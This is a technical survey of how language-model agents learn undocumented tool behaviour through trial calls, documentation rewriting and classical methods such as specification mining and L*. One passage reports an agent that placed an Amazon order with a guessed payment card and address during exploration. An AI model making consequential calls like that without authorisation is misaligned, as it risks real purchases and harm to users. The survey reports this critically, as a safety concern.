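Here *q* is the user's request, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is everything that happened before step *i*, and *r*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ are the teacher's reasoning and call at that step. π_θ is the probability that the student, with weights θ, assigns to that reasoning and call. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to do what the teacher did, including the trial calls.

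Reinforcement learning follows. The student makes four attempts at each request, and training adjusts its weights to maximize

```
E [ R_fmt + R_corr ]
```

R_fmt is 1 if the attempt follows the required format and 0 otherwise. R_corr is 1 if another model, DeepSeek-V3, judges that the final answer resolves the request. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same request and makes the better ones more likely. Trial calls receive no separate reward, so this stage makes them more likely only if they lead to better answers.

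Qiao, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Making Language Models Better Tool Learners with Execution Feedback*, had already used imitation followed by reinforcement to teach models when a tool is worth calling.

Gao and colleagues tested ToolMaster on StableToolBench, whose requests resemble the training data, and on two benchmarks from outside that data. TMDB has questions about films that require calls to a large movie database, and ToolHop has questions that require using several tools in sequence. All figures are percentages of requests solved.

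| Model | StableToolBench | TMDB | ToolHop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 43.4 | 69.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation without trial calls | 53.8 | 65.0 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ToolMaster | 66.4 | 86.0 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, ToolMaster | 66.3 | 82.0 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4o, no further training | 60.2 | 80.0 | 45.3 |

With ToolMaster, the small Qwen2.5-7B scored higher than GPT-4o on StableToolBench and TMDB. On ToolHop, GPT-4o still beat it clearly, but beat Qwen3-8B only narrowly. Imitation without trial calls made Qwen2.5-7B worse on TMDB, which supports Gao and colleagues' argument that copying fixed solutions prepares a model poorly for new tools.

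### How much the trial calls contribute

Most of the rise from 43.4% to 66.4% has little to do with trial calls. Comparing the full method with the 53.8% model also overstates their effect, because that model had no reinforcement learning. For a fairer comparison, Gao and colleagues trained a version in both stages but left trial calls and self-correction out of the imitation examples. It scored 61.5%, so the full method added about 5 of the 23 points. Without reinforcement learning, removing only the trial phase lowered the score by just over 4 points.

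ToolMaster's main example is also less convincing than it looks. The question is how many more letters one person's first name has than the first name of another person's sibling. ToolMaster first tests a tool that extracts first names, then finds the sibling and gets the right answer. A model trained with a competing method fails because it gives the family-relationship tool a parameter that doesn't exist. But ToolMaster calls that tool correctly the first time, without having tested it in the trial phase.

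In *ToolCompass*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) ran ToolMaster on the newer Qwen3.5 models and found hardly any advantage over plain GRPO on unfamiliar apps. Plain GRPO doesn't train the model to imitate trial calls. They held Amazon and Gmail out of the training data and tested the models on AppWorld tasks that need those apps. The 4B model solved 57.6% of the tasks with ToolMaster and 56.8% with plain GRPO. For the 9B model, the figures were 61.9% and 61.2%.

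On another benchmark, FTRL, ToolMaster helped the 4B model with familiar tools but lowered its score on unfamiliar ones, which the method is meant to help with, from 60.4% to 48.3%. This is weak evidence because only 32 tasks involved unfamiliar tools, and a model can lose points just for making trial calls, since the scoring penalizes extra calls. Fang and colleagues were also promoting a competing method. The AppWorld result is harder to dismiss because it depends only on whether the model completed the task.

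### Useful and wasted trials

One explanation is that GRPO gives every call in an attempt the same credit, so when an attempt succeeds, training reinforces its pointless calls along with its useful ones. Fang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 sort the calls that different versions of Qwen3.5-4B made on the Amazon and Gmail tasks. A trial counted as useful if it was plausible and revealed something new and relevant. The model trained with GRPO made an average of 31.6 calls per task, including 10.5 useful trials and 12.8 unproductive ones.

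Discouraging trials alone didn't help. MatchTIR, a method that rewards calls for matching a reference solution, reduced the total to 20.9 calls, but only 4.2 of these were useful trials, and the model solved fewer tasks than with GRPO (54.0% against 56.8%). ToolCompass instead trains the model to form similar representations of calls that do the same thing, even in different apps, so that experience searching on Spotify can help it search on Amazon. The resulting model made 12.6 useful trials and 4.1 unproductive ones, and solved 64.8% of the tasks.

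The 9B version reached 70.0%, compared with 63.1% for GPT-5.5 and 58.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, both since superseded. Neither of those two models was trained specifically for AppWorld, so the gap doesn't mean that the small model explores better in general.

A trial call can be useful but unsafe. In one successful run, the agent tried to place an Amazon order with a guessed payment card and address. In a live shop, this would have bought something if the guesses had been right. GPT-5.6 labelled the call useful because the resulting error showed that the agent had to look up the real card and address.

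### Learning across several attempts

ToolMaster's reward covers a single attempt, so exploration has to pay off before that attempt ends. In December 2025, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a model up to three attempts at the same task and trained it to maximize

```
J(θ) = E [ Σₙ γ_trajⁿ Σₜ γ_stepᵗ rₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ ]
```

The inner sum adds up the rewards within attempt *n*, counting later steps slightly less. The outer sum adds up these totals across attempts, starting from *n* = 0, and discounts each further attempt by γ_traj, which Jiang and colleagues set to 0.6. Ignoring the discount within attempts, a success worth 1 on the first attempt is worth 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the actions in a failed first attempt get credit (0.6) if the second succeeds, so the model has a reason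 to use the first attempt to gather information. Between attempts, the model also writes down what went wrong and what to try next.

With Jiang and colleagues' method, Qwen3-4B scored 11 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning in the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 points higher in Minesweeper and 19 points higher in a simulated online shop. They didn't test the method on APIs. It also restarts every attempt from the same initial state, which is easy in a game but often impossible with a live service.

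### Knowledge of one tool or a habit for all tools

A model could learn from practising on `book_room` that the tool reads dates month first. This would save trial calls in every later booking, but it wouldn't help with another hotel's tool, and it would become wrong if the developers switched the order. Models fine-tuned by Wang and colleagues' method are especially vulnerable to such changes, because they work without documentation and so wouldn't be given even an announced update. Fine-tuning on new tools can also make a model forget old ones, although Wang and colleagues largely prevented this by mixing in earlier examples.

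A habit of testing tools doesn't go out of date in the same way. A model with this habit could test `book_room` again on the next task and notice the new date order, if the response revealed it. But the evidence that such habits carry over to new tools is mixed, and the model has to repeat its test calls on each task unless it saves what it learns. ToolEVO, Chen and colleagues' method of training on altered tools, aims to teach the related habit of recovering when a known tool has changed.

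Both approaches need a safe place to make trial calls. Practising on the live hotel service with Wang and colleagues' budget could leave up to 240 unwanted bookings. ToolMaster would make fewer trial calls, but it makes them while handling a real user's request. Gao and colleagues warn that ToolMaster's tendency to explore could be unsafe with tools that modify data, and they recommend strict safeguards or a sandbox.

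## Writing better tool documentation from observed behaviour

After trial calls show how `book_room` parses dates, a language model can write the rule into the tool's documentation. This doesn't change the agent's weights, and every agent that later receives the tool reads the new text.

Suppose the documentation describes the date like this:

```
Before: Date of the stay, e.g. 05/05/2027
```

The example doesn't help, because 5 May looks the same in either order. After the tool has rejected `25/04/2027` and accepted `04/25/2027`, a model can rewrite the description:

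```
After:  Date of the stay as MM/DD/YYYY, month first.
        Write 25 April 2027 as 04/25/2027.
```

With the rewritten documentation, the next agent can book 3 April correctly on its first call, even though no earlier call used that date. The documentation is useful because it generalises from the calls the model made, but this also means it can be wrong.

### DRAFT: explore, analyse, rewrite

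Qu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *From Exploration to Mastery*, introduced DRAFT, which takes a tool and its existing documentation and returns a revised description. A language model plays three roles in each round:

1. As explorer, it writes a plausible user request and a call that would serve it, then makes the call. If the request is too similar to an earlier one, it writes another.
2. As analyser, it compares the result with the current documentation and suggests changes.
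3. As rewriter, it revises the documentation and proposes what to explore next.

After round *i*, DRAFT compares the new text *t*ᵢ with the previous version:

```
Δ = [ sim(tᵢ, tᵢ₋₁) + BLEU(tᵢ, tᵢ₋₁) ] / 2
```

Here sim measures similarity of meaning, and BLEU measures how many word sequences the two texts share. DRAFT stops after five rounds, or earlier if Δ exceeds 0.75, which means the text has nearly stopped changing. It makes one call per round, so each tool gets at most five calls, compared with up to 240 in simulated trial and error.

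In one of Qu and colleagues' examples, the original description of a film-database function that looks up a person contained a leftover note about a past update. The explorer requested the person with ID 12345 and received a record with fields such as birthday and date of death. The rewritten description explains what the function does and returns, and includes an example call. It also explains an optional parameter, `append_to_response`, which the explorer's call didn't use, so at least part of the new text came from another source.

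Qu and colleagues tested the descriptions on film, music and general API tasks. They measured how often the model called the right tools in the right order, which doesn't show whether the arguments or the final answer were correct. These are the percentages for GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

| Method | Film (TMDB) | Music (Spotify) | General (ToolBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documentation | 71.0 | 28.1 | 37.0 |
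| Original documentation, with search | 74.0 | 64.9 | 41.0 |
| DRAFT | 88.0 | 70.2 | 51.0 |

The model achieved most of the rise from 28.1% to 70.2% on Spotify with the original documentation, reaching 64.9% when it used a search procedure that let it back out of a failed path and try another. DRAFT beat that procedure by 5 to 14 points. Descriptions written by GPT-4o also helped GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B.

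More rewriting isn't always better. When Qu and colleagues made DRAFT complete all five rounds for every tool, GPT-4o's score on the film tasks fell from 88% to 80%. They suspect that later rounds added redundant detail. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) likewise found that one rewrite produced most of the available improvement in a production system, although it measured only whether the system chose the right skill, not whether the skill then worked.

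### Play2Prompt: start from calls that work

DRAFT never tests a new description on tasks before accepting it. Such a test needs requests with known correct calls, which a new tool usually lacks. *PLAY2PROMPT* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the ToolCompass researchers) creates these pairs by starting with a call and then writing a request to match it.

For `book_room`, a model would try different arguments until a call worked, such as `04/25/2027` for two guests. It would then write a request that this call satisfies ("Book a room for two on 25 April 2027") and an answer based on the tool's output. Each example has the score

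```
R = R_q + λ R_e
```

R_q is a language model's rating of the example's quality, from 1 to 3. R_e is the negative of the agent's score on the example when the agent uses the original documentation, and λ is 1. Play2Prompt therefore favours clear examples that the agent currently gets wrong.

Next, a model proposes several new descriptions. Play2Prompt gives each one to the agent and measures how many of the examples the agent gets right. It keeps the best descriptions and uses the remaining errors to revise them. It then returns the highest-scoring description and a few of the examples for the agent's prompt.

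In one case, the documentation listed `start_date` and `end_date` as required parameters, but the tool now used `from` and `to` and made both optional. The contradictory errors confused the model at first, but it then found that it could answer some requests without dates. After further revisions, it identified the new names.

Play2Prompt raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) from 92.4% to 94.9%, and that of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B from 85.9% to 92.9%. When Fang and colleagues deleted about half of the parameter descriptions, GPT-3.5's score fell from 87.0% to 77.8%. Play2Prompt brought it back to 87.3%.

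The examples usually helped more than the descriptions. On StableToolBench, Llama-3.3-70B solved 63.1% of requests with neither, 64.4% with new descriptions, 67.8% with examples and 69.2% with both. This suggests that an agent loses useful information when a rewriter turns working calls into prose and then discards the calls.

Play2Prompt relies on guessing to find working arguments. Fang and colleagues point out that this fails when a parameter is a long ID or an access token that has to come from another tool.

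### ToolObserver: learn from whole tasks

Some behaviour is hard to see when a model tests one tool at a time. Samaya AI's *When Tool Documentation Falls Short* gives the example of a market-data tool whose prices appear live but are an hour old. An agent might notice the delay only by comparing the prices with another source.

ToolObserver, which Hallinan and colleagues introduced with OpaqueToolsBench, learns from complete attempts at tasks. A second model, the editor, reads the record of each attempt and revises the tool descriptions, which can be empty at the start.

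```
OFFLINE: many training tasks, correct answers or scores known
repeat K times:
    records = agent attempts all training tasks using docs
    proposals = []
    for each batch of records:
        proposals.add(editor(batch, answers_or_scores, docs))
    docs = merge(proposals)      # keep rules that recur
return docs

ONLINE: one new task, correct answer unknown
repeat up to K times:
    record = agent attempts the task using docs
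    new_docs = editor(record, docs)
    if new_docs == docs: stop
    docs = new_docs
agent attempts the task again using docs
```

Offline mode suits a fixed set of tools that an agent will use for many tasks. Hallinan and colleagues ran it for three rounds, with ten attempts in each batch. The editor could judge each attempt using the correct answer or a score for how well it went.

Online mode is for tools the agent first encounters during a user's task. The agent can learn only from outputs and error messages, and it may attempt the task up to ten times before the final run. If the task uses a live `book_room` tool, the agent could book a room on each attempt.

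### Results on OpaqueToolsBench

OpaqueToolsBench has three environments. In BFCL-Opaque, Hallinan and colleagues replaced function names with labels such as `function_1` and removed some or all of the remaining documentation. Each BFCL-Opaque task has its own small set of functions, so ToolObserver works online. In the other two environments, every task uses the same tools and ToolObserver learns offline.

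The chess environment offers the agent several engines that take the same input and suggest a move. In one version, each engine plays well in one phase of the game and makes random legal moves in the others. In the other version, three engines differ only in strength, with Elo ratings of 1200, 1800 and 2400. The third environment, BrowseComp Domains, has hard research questions and nine search tools, each covering a different part of a document collection. One version adds a tenth tool that searches the whole collection.

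ToolObserver did best on the anonymous functions. Starting with only the labels as documentation, GPT-5 completed 80% of the tasks using ToolObserver's descriptions and 44% using Play2Prompt's. When GPT-5 had the real descriptions but no parameters, it initially kept calling functions without arguments and completed none of the tasks. ToolObserver raised its completion rate to 86%, close to the 95% it reached with the full documentation.

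The gains were smaller in chess and search. The chess figures are the percentage of turns on which GPT-5 chose the best engine, and the search figures are the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

| Tools | Undocumented | Play2Prompt | ToolObserver | True documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, by phase | 23.5 | 35.8 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Chess, by strength | 24.9 | 0.25 | 29.1 | 100 |
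| Search, nine tools | 18.1 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 22.5 |
| Search, ten tools | 21.8 | 15.8 | 22.1 | 27.8 |

When the engines differed in strength, GPT-5 picked the best one less than a third of the time even with ToolObserver, which is worse than choosing at random. Hallinan and colleagues argue that a weaker engine is often good enough to win, and GPT-5's playing rating did rise from 1572 to 1756. But with the true documentation, it reached 2341 by always using the strongest engine.

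In the search environment, ToolObserver's documentation worked almost as well as the true documentation with nine tools and cut the average number of calls from 10.0 to 6.3. With ten tools, it gained 0.3 points, or about two of the 747 test questions. The results for GPT-5-mini are also noisy. With nine tools, EasyTool, which condenses documentation without calling the tools, scored 7.1% to ToolObserver's 3.2%. Hallinan and colleagues dismiss this difference as chance, yet they count ToolObserver's similar rise with ten tools, from 9.7% to 12.8%, as a significant improvement.

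The method improves on the baselines by 18.6% on average, but the gains are large on simple functions and small elsewhere. Samaya AI notes that the method helps most when the agent starts with little more than anonymous names.

The claim that ToolObserver uses 3.5 to 7.5 times fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than Play2Prompt applies only to BFCL-Opaque. There, Play2Prompt used about 1.7 million tokens to test hundreds of functions in advance, most of them irrelevant to any given task, while ToolObserver examined only the functions each task needed. The difference would probably be smaller for a company whose agents use the same few tools every day, because the company could test those tools once and reuse the descriptions.

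The editor's ability also matters. On a subset of the anonymous functions, GPT-5-mini completed 62% of tasks with GPT-5 as editor and 54% when it edited for itself. GPT-5's completion rate fell by only two points when GPT-5-mini was the editor. According to a summary of Hallinan and colleagues' May 2026 conference talk, most current agents adapt poorly to opaque tools. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two OpenAI models, which the company has since replaced with stronger ones.

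### Learning from recorded calls alone

All three methods can make new calls to the tool. Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2025), in *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents*, asked how much an agent could learn from a record of another agent's calls. They used three simulated workplaces, WorkBench (office tasks), τ-Bench (customer service for a shop) and CRMArena (customer records). For each function, they collected demonstrations from tasks successfully completed by an agent that had the real documentation. Each demonstration showed the task, the earlier steps and the call.

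They then withheld the documentation and gave a new agent either the demonstrations themselves, documentation that a model had written from them, or that documentation with example calls attached. These are the success rates for o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, with five demonstrations per function:

| Text given to the agent | WorkBench | τ-Bench | CRMArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documentation | 24.2 | 78.6 | 72.1 |
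| Demonstrations | 41.5 | 48.5 | 69.2 |
| Generated documentation | 28.9 | 10.4 | 52.3 |
| Generated documentation with example calls | 32.6 | 41.0 | 60.5 |

As with Play2Prompt, keeping the actual calls helped. On τ-Bench, o3-mini scored 68 points lower with generated documentation alone than with the original documentation, and attaching example calls recovered 31 of those points. GPT-4o had a larger drop on CRMArena, from 84.5% of tasks solved with the original documentation to 8.2% with generated documentation.

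The demonstrations worked better than the original documentation on WorkBench, but Patel and colleagues caution that many test tasks closely resembled the demonstrated ones. An agent could copy a call and change the details without understanding the function.

o3-mini also practised on training tasks while a language model criticized each tool call. Rewriting the documentation after this practice made almost no difference on WorkBench, where the success rate stayed at around 30%. A separate list of guidelines and warnings raised it to between 39% and 43%. For instance, the agent had been using a customer's name as the ID when deleting the customer, and the guidelines included an instruction to look up the ID first. But o3-mini scored 44% with the original demonstrations and no practice. On τ-Bench, its success rate stayed at or below 10% with every written form.

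### How a false rule becomes documentation

Imagine that a model had tested `book_room` with four dates. The tool rejected `25/04/2027` and `13/06/2027` but accepted `03/04/2027` and `12/05/2027`. A rewriter might produce this:

```
Accepts bookings only for the first 12 days of each month.
```

The rule fits all four calls but is false. An agent that trusts it will tell a user that no room is available on 25 April instead of making the call that would disprove the rule. Its requests for earlier days will all succeed and seem to confirm the rule, but most will book the wrong date.

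In τ-Bench's shop, half of the functions take an order number that must begin with "#". When the agent left it out, the tool returned "Order not found", which doesn't indicate that the format is the problem. The model judging these calls also marked some correct ones as wrong. In two of three trials, the resulting guidelines included an instruction to remove the "#". When Patel and colleagues put the correct rule into the guidelines by hand, the success rate rose from 10% to 49%.

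More calls don't necessarily prevent this. In WorkBench, some generated descriptions stated that two optional time fields were required and should include a time zone, which caused errors. The mistake became more common as the number of demonstrations grew. Patel and colleagues suspect that the writer treated the fields as required because it saw them in so many calls. A successful call that omitted the fields would have been better evidence than many more calls that included them.

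Hallinan and colleagues' chess descriptions contain false rules too. One describes the engine that plays well only in the opening, and at random afterwards, as a tool for "simplified positions, especially endgames". Others describe the weakest of the three all-round engines as a specialist in decisive attacks and the strongest as a specialist in solid defence, although these engines differ only in strength. Hallinan and colleagues present such descriptions as evidence that ToolObserver learns the nuances of each tool. It seems more likely that the editor mistook noise for real differences, since its instructions were to identify what set each tool apart.

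Each method has some protection against false rules:

- **DRAFT** varies its requests and checks the documentation against the tool's output. Its stopping rule measures only whether the text has settled, so a false rule that survives two rounds unchanged can help to end the search.
- **Play2Prompt** rejects descriptions that lead the agent to the wrong calls on its examples. But if the tool accepts `03/04/2027` and the model assumes this means 3 April, the example itself is wrong and will reward a description with the wrong date order.
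- **ToolObserver's offline mode** has correct answers or scores, and its merging step treats a pattern that appears in only one or two batches as noise. The same instructions also ask for patterns that no single batch analysis identified, which weakens the filter.
- **ToolObserver's online mode** has neither of these checks. Its editor treats a description as accurate if the call succeeded and returned the expected output, and `{"accepted": true}` could easily pass.

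Newer methods try to make rewriting more cautious. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) draws rules from both successful and failed attempts, then trains a model to write descriptions that include those rules. *DOCSCHISEL* (2026) first checks whether the documentation caused a failure, since the agent may have made a mistake instead. It also bases each version on the original text so that errors don't build up through repeated rewriting. This should work well when the original is incomplete but may be less helpful when it is out of date.

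A more direct check is to make a call that should fail if the new rule is true. If `book_room` took bookings only for the first 12 days of a month, it would reject 25 April in any format. A call with `04/25/2027` would succeed and disprove the rule. DRAFT, Play2Prompt and ToolObserver might make such a call by chance, but none of them requires one before accepting a new description.

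## How software engineers infer undocumented behaviour

Software engineers had to work out how undocumented programs behave long before language models existed. In some methods, they study records of past calls, while in others they make new calls and build a model of the program from its responses. These methods are stricter than asking a language model to rewrite a tool's description, and they show how much evidence it takes to be sure of a rule.

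| Method | What it observes | What it infers | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification mining | Recorded runs of working programs | Legal call orders, or conditions on values | At most, that a rule fits the recorded runs |
| Active automata learning | Responses to calls it chooses | A state machine | An exact model, if something can correct its wrong guesses |
| API fuzzing | An API's description and its responses | Which calls depend on which others | That the failures it triggers are real |
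| Protocol reverse engineering | Messages exchanged with running software | The protocol's state machine | The same as the learning method it uses |

### Mining rules from recorded calls

Specification mining infers the rules for using software from records of programs that use it. In *Mining Specifications*, Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002) wanted rules about the order of calls, because bug-finding tools need them and programmers rarely write them down. Their main example is the socket interface, which programs use to communicate over a network. A server has to call `socket`, `bind` and `listen` in that order, then `accept` for each new connection. It reads from and writes to the connection, closes it, and eventually closes the original socket.

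Their miner finds this order in five steps:

1. It records every call that a running program makes, with the arguments and results.
2. It links calls that share a value. If `socket` returns 7 and `bind` receives 7, then `bind` depends on `socket`. An expert has to specify in advance which arguments can form such links.
3. It extracts short scenarios of linked calls and gives their values standard names, so that work on connection 8 looks the same as work on connection 10.
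4. It builds a state machine that could have produced these scenarios. A state machine lists the situations, or states, that a system can be in and which calls lead from one to another.
5. It removes the transitions that the scenarios rarely use.

The last step assumes that common behaviour is correct, so the miner can learn from programs with bugs as long as the bugs rarely show up in the records.

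That condition didn't hold when Ammons and colleagues tested the miner on programs for X11, a window system. X11's conventions require a program that takes control of the selection (the text a user has highlighted for copying) to pass on the time of the event that prompted it to do so. Several of the programs broke this rule, and the miner couldn't find the rule when it learned from all the programs together. The researchers then went through 16 programs one at a time, and an expert examined each one that didn't fit the rule mined so far. Five broke the written rule, two because of bugs and three for harmless reasons. Six were correct, but the mined rule was too narrow for them because it included habits of the earlier programs. The final mined rule closely matched the written one.

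ToolObserver, the documentation editor described earlier, relies on a similar assumption when it treats a pattern found in only one or two batches as noise. Both methods can discard a rare but legitimate use of a tool or keep a common mistake.

### Conditions that always held

Daikon infers conditions on values instead of the order of calls. As Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007) explain in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, Daikon starts with 75 kinds of condition, such as "*x* is never zero", "*x* is at most *y*" and "this list is sorted". It applies them to a running program's variables and discards any that a recorded value contradicts. It reports the remaining conditions, except those with so few observations that they could easily have survived by chance.

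In an early study, *Dynamically discovering likely program invariants to support program evolution* (2001), Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues found that this procedure recovered the conditions already stated for a set of textbook-style programs. But the procedure can also report conditions that the code doesn't require. In the 2007 paper, Daikon analysed a stack, a list where a program adds and removes items at one end. It reported that no program had created the stack with a negative capacity, and that no item in the stack was null (an empty value). The first is a real requirement, since the code would fail with a negative capacity. The second was true only because the test program never added a null. Both conditions held throughout the recorded run, so the record couldn't show which one the code required.

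Running the same test program a thousand more times wouldn't help, because Daikon's statistical check guards against coincidences, not against patterns that the program produces on every run. The false rule that `book_room` accepts only the first 12 days of a month could survive hundreds of successful calls in the same way.

Engineers can check Daikon's output if they have access to the code. Ernst and colleagues report that an automatic checker for Java could prove over 95% of the conditions. An agent usually can't run such a check on a hosted tool.

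A record that contains only successful calls doesn't show which other calls would fail. Suppose nobody in the record reads a file more than twice after opening it. The tool might allow only two reads or have no limit, and someone would have to try a third read to find out. Ammons and colleagues cite a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold, which shows that no method can reliably identify every possible state machine from valid examples alone. In *Testing Mined Specifications*, Gabel and Su (2012) likewise trace false rules to the way mining tools generalise from examples, which is never logically certain. The language model that marked optional time fields as required in WorkBench made the same kind of mistake.

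### L*: learning from chosen calls

Active automata learning algorithms make their own calls and build a state machine from the responses. Most descend from L*, which Dana Angluin introduced in 1987. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defines the two kinds of query that L* uses. A membership query tests whether a specific example belongs to the unknown set. An equivalence query tests whether a complete guess at the set is right. If the guess is wrong, the answer includes a counterexample, which is an example where the guess and the set differ.

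A membership query on a tool means resetting it, making a sequence of calls and reading the last response. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed state machine predicts the tool's response to every possible sequence of calls.

L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row represents a sequence of calls already made, and each column represents what the learner tries next. If two rows have different entries, the sequences must have left the tool in different states. Before proposing a state machine, L* makes sure that the table has two properties, described here as in *A research agenda for active automata learning* by Fortz, Ghassemi and colleagues (2026):

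- **Closed:** adding any one call to a main row's sequence gives a row that matches some main row. If it doesn't, the learner has found a new state and adds the new sequence to the main rows.
- **Consistent:** if two main rows match, they still match after the same call is added to both. If they don't, the two sequences led to different states after all, and the learner adds a column that tells them apart.

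### A tool with three calls

An invented file tool has three calls: `open`, `read` and `close`. The file starts closed. `open` works only on a closed file, and `read` and `close` work only on an open one. The tool also has an undocumented limit of two reads each time the file is opened. A failed call changes nothing.

Angluin's original algorithm records a yes or no for each sequence. The version below records the tool's response to the last call in the sequence, an adaptation that Fortz and colleagues describe as easy. The columns start as the three single calls.

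With no earlier calls, `open` succeeds, while `read` and `close` fail. After `open`, the results are reversed. This row matches none of the main rows, so the learner adds it to them and tries each call after `open`. The results after `open, read` are the same as after `open`, because the tool still allows one more read. The results after `open, close` are the same as at the start. After 21 membership queries, the table is closed and consistent, and it gives a state machine with two states, file closed and file open. According to this model, a user can read an open file any number of times.

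The model is wrong, so an equivalence query returns a counterexample, such as `open, read, read, read`. The model predicts that the last read will succeed, but the tool returns an error. L* adds the counterexample and its shorter beginnings to the main rows. The table is no longer consistent, because `open` and `open, read` have matching rows but behave differently after one more `read`. The learner adds the column `read, read`, which records the second response, and finds four different rows:

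| Calls already made | `open` | `read` | `close` | `read, read` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ok | error | error | error |
| `open` | error | ok | ok | ok |
| `open, read` | error | ok | ok | error |
| `open, read, read` | error | error | ok | error |

These are the tool's four actual states: closed, open with two reads left, open with one left, and open with none left. The second equivalence query confirms the model. The full table, including the rows L* needs for checking, has 64 cells, and filling them takes 59 different sequences of calls.

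### How many queries L* needs

Angluin proved that the running time of L* is polynomial in *n*, the number of states in the smallest correct machine, and *m*, the length of the longest counterexample. This means that it grows no faster than some fixed power of these numbers. The size of the table gives an explicit limit for the original yes-or-no version, where *k* is the number of different calls:

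```
membership queries ≤ (k + 1) · (n + m(n − 1)) · n
wrong guesses      ≤ n − 1
```

Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so there are at most *n* − 1 counterexamples, and each adds at most *m* main rows. The empty sequence and the rows that close the table add at most *n* more. Each main row needs up to *k* extensions, which gives the factor *k* + 1. The final factor *n* is the maximum number of columns.

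Later algorithms need fewer queries. L* originally added every beginning of a counterexample to the table, but *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* (Fisman, 2018) describes versions that extract one useful ending instead. The best of these needs on the order of *kn*² + *n* log *m* membership queries, so a long counterexample adds few queries. According to *Learnlib 10 Years Later* (2025), algorithms in the widely used LearnLib software still usually work with membership and equivalence queries.

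This efficiency depends on counterexamples. Angluin considered a machine that accepts only one secret string of *n* binary digits. A learner that gets only yes-or-no answers, with no counterexamples, may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries to find the string, which is over a million for 20 digits. A tool feature that works only after one exact sequence of calls would be just as hard to discover by trial and error.

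### When nobody can confirm the model

Real tools don't answer equivalence queries. A hotel's server, for example, can return the result of a booking, but it can't compare a state machine with its own code. Its developers might not be able to make that comparison either if the behaviour comes from old code that nobody fully understands. Engineers therefore test the state machine's predictions and treat any that fail as counterexamples.

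One way is to draw test sequences at random. Angluin shows that if the model passes enough of them, it is probably approximately correct. Suppose we will accept a model that is wrong on a fraction ε of cases, and a probability δ of accepting a worse one. It is enough for the *i*th proposed model to pass this many tests, rounded up:

```
qᵢ = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)
```

If the *i*th model the learner proposes is wrong more often than ε, it passes *q*ᵢ random tests with a probability of at most (1 − ε) to the power *q*ᵢ, which is no more than δ/2ⁱ. These probabilities sum to at most δ over all the models the learner might propose. With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, the first model must pass 369 tests and the second 439.

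For the file tool, only one of the 81 possible four-call sequences exposes the limit of two reads. A batch of 369 random four-call sequences would miss it only about 1% of the time. But if the tool allowed ten reads, the shortest revealing sequence would be `open` followed by eleven reads, one of 531,441 possible twelve-call sequences. The model with unlimited reads would then almost certainly pass random testing. The guarantee would still hold, since that model is wrong on far fewer than 1% of the random sequences, but someone reading a long file would hit the limit every time. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the tests resemble the way people will use the tool.

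Engineers can also prove the model correct with a finite set of tests if they can assume that the tool has at most *d* more states than the model. In the worst case, the tests have to include every possible sequence of *d* calls. If there are *k* possible calls, that makes *k* to the power *d* sequences. With ten reads allowed, the tool has 12 states and the first model has two, so the tests would have to cover 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences. The engineers would also have to guess that ten extra states were enough.

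In practice, the number of queries needed depends mostly on how many states the software has. Aarts and colleagues used between 855 and 1,696 queries per card to learn models of European bank cards with four to eight states. *Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software* describes a model of industrial software with 77 inputs and 3,410 states, which took about 60 million queries. At one query per second, that would take almost two years.

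Arguments make the problem harder because L* treats every distinct call as a separate input, so `book_room` with 365 possible dates would have at least 365 inputs. Engineers usually write a translation layer that groups them, for example into "valid date" and "invalid date", but the grouping limits what the algorithm can detect. If the layer treats all valid dates alike and records only whether the tool accepted the call, L* can't detect that a request for 3 April books a room for 4 March. Someone has to suspect that the tool may swap the day and month before the algorithm can test for it.

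### RESTler: which call has to come first

API fuzzing sends a service many automatically generated requests to make it fail. Often a request needs an identifier that the service creates during an earlier request, and random guesses won't produce a valid one. Play2Prompt, the description-writing method covered earlier, has the same difficulty with long IDs.

Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk (2019) addressed this with *RESTler*, a program that starts from an API's OpenAPI description. Suppose the hotel's API has a `POST /bookings` request that creates a booking and returns a `booking_id`, and a `DELETE /bookings/{booking_id}` request that cancels one. RESTler infers that the second request needs a value the first one produces, so it sends the `POST` request first and uses the returned identifier in the `DELETE` request.

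RESTler then builds longer sequences one request at a time, using the responses to determine which to extend. If the service rejects request C after requests A and B, RESTler avoids that combination in later tests. This saves a lot of work, because even 20 kinds of request allow 8,000 sequences of three. Atlidakis and colleagues used RESTler to find 28 bugs in GitLab, a service for hosting code, and several more in Microsoft's cloud services. The owners confirmed and fixed them.

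An agent could use the same inference to plan its trial calls, although it may have less information. The definition of `book_room` describes only the tool's inputs, so the agent would have to make a booking to see which identifiers the tool returns. It should also be careful about ruling out a combination after one refusal, since the service might only have been busy.

RESTler finds bugs mainly through server errors, so it isn't suited to a tool that does the wrong thing and reports success. RESTler could book and cancel hundreds of rooms without detecting that the dates were wrong.

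### A security flaw in a learned state machine

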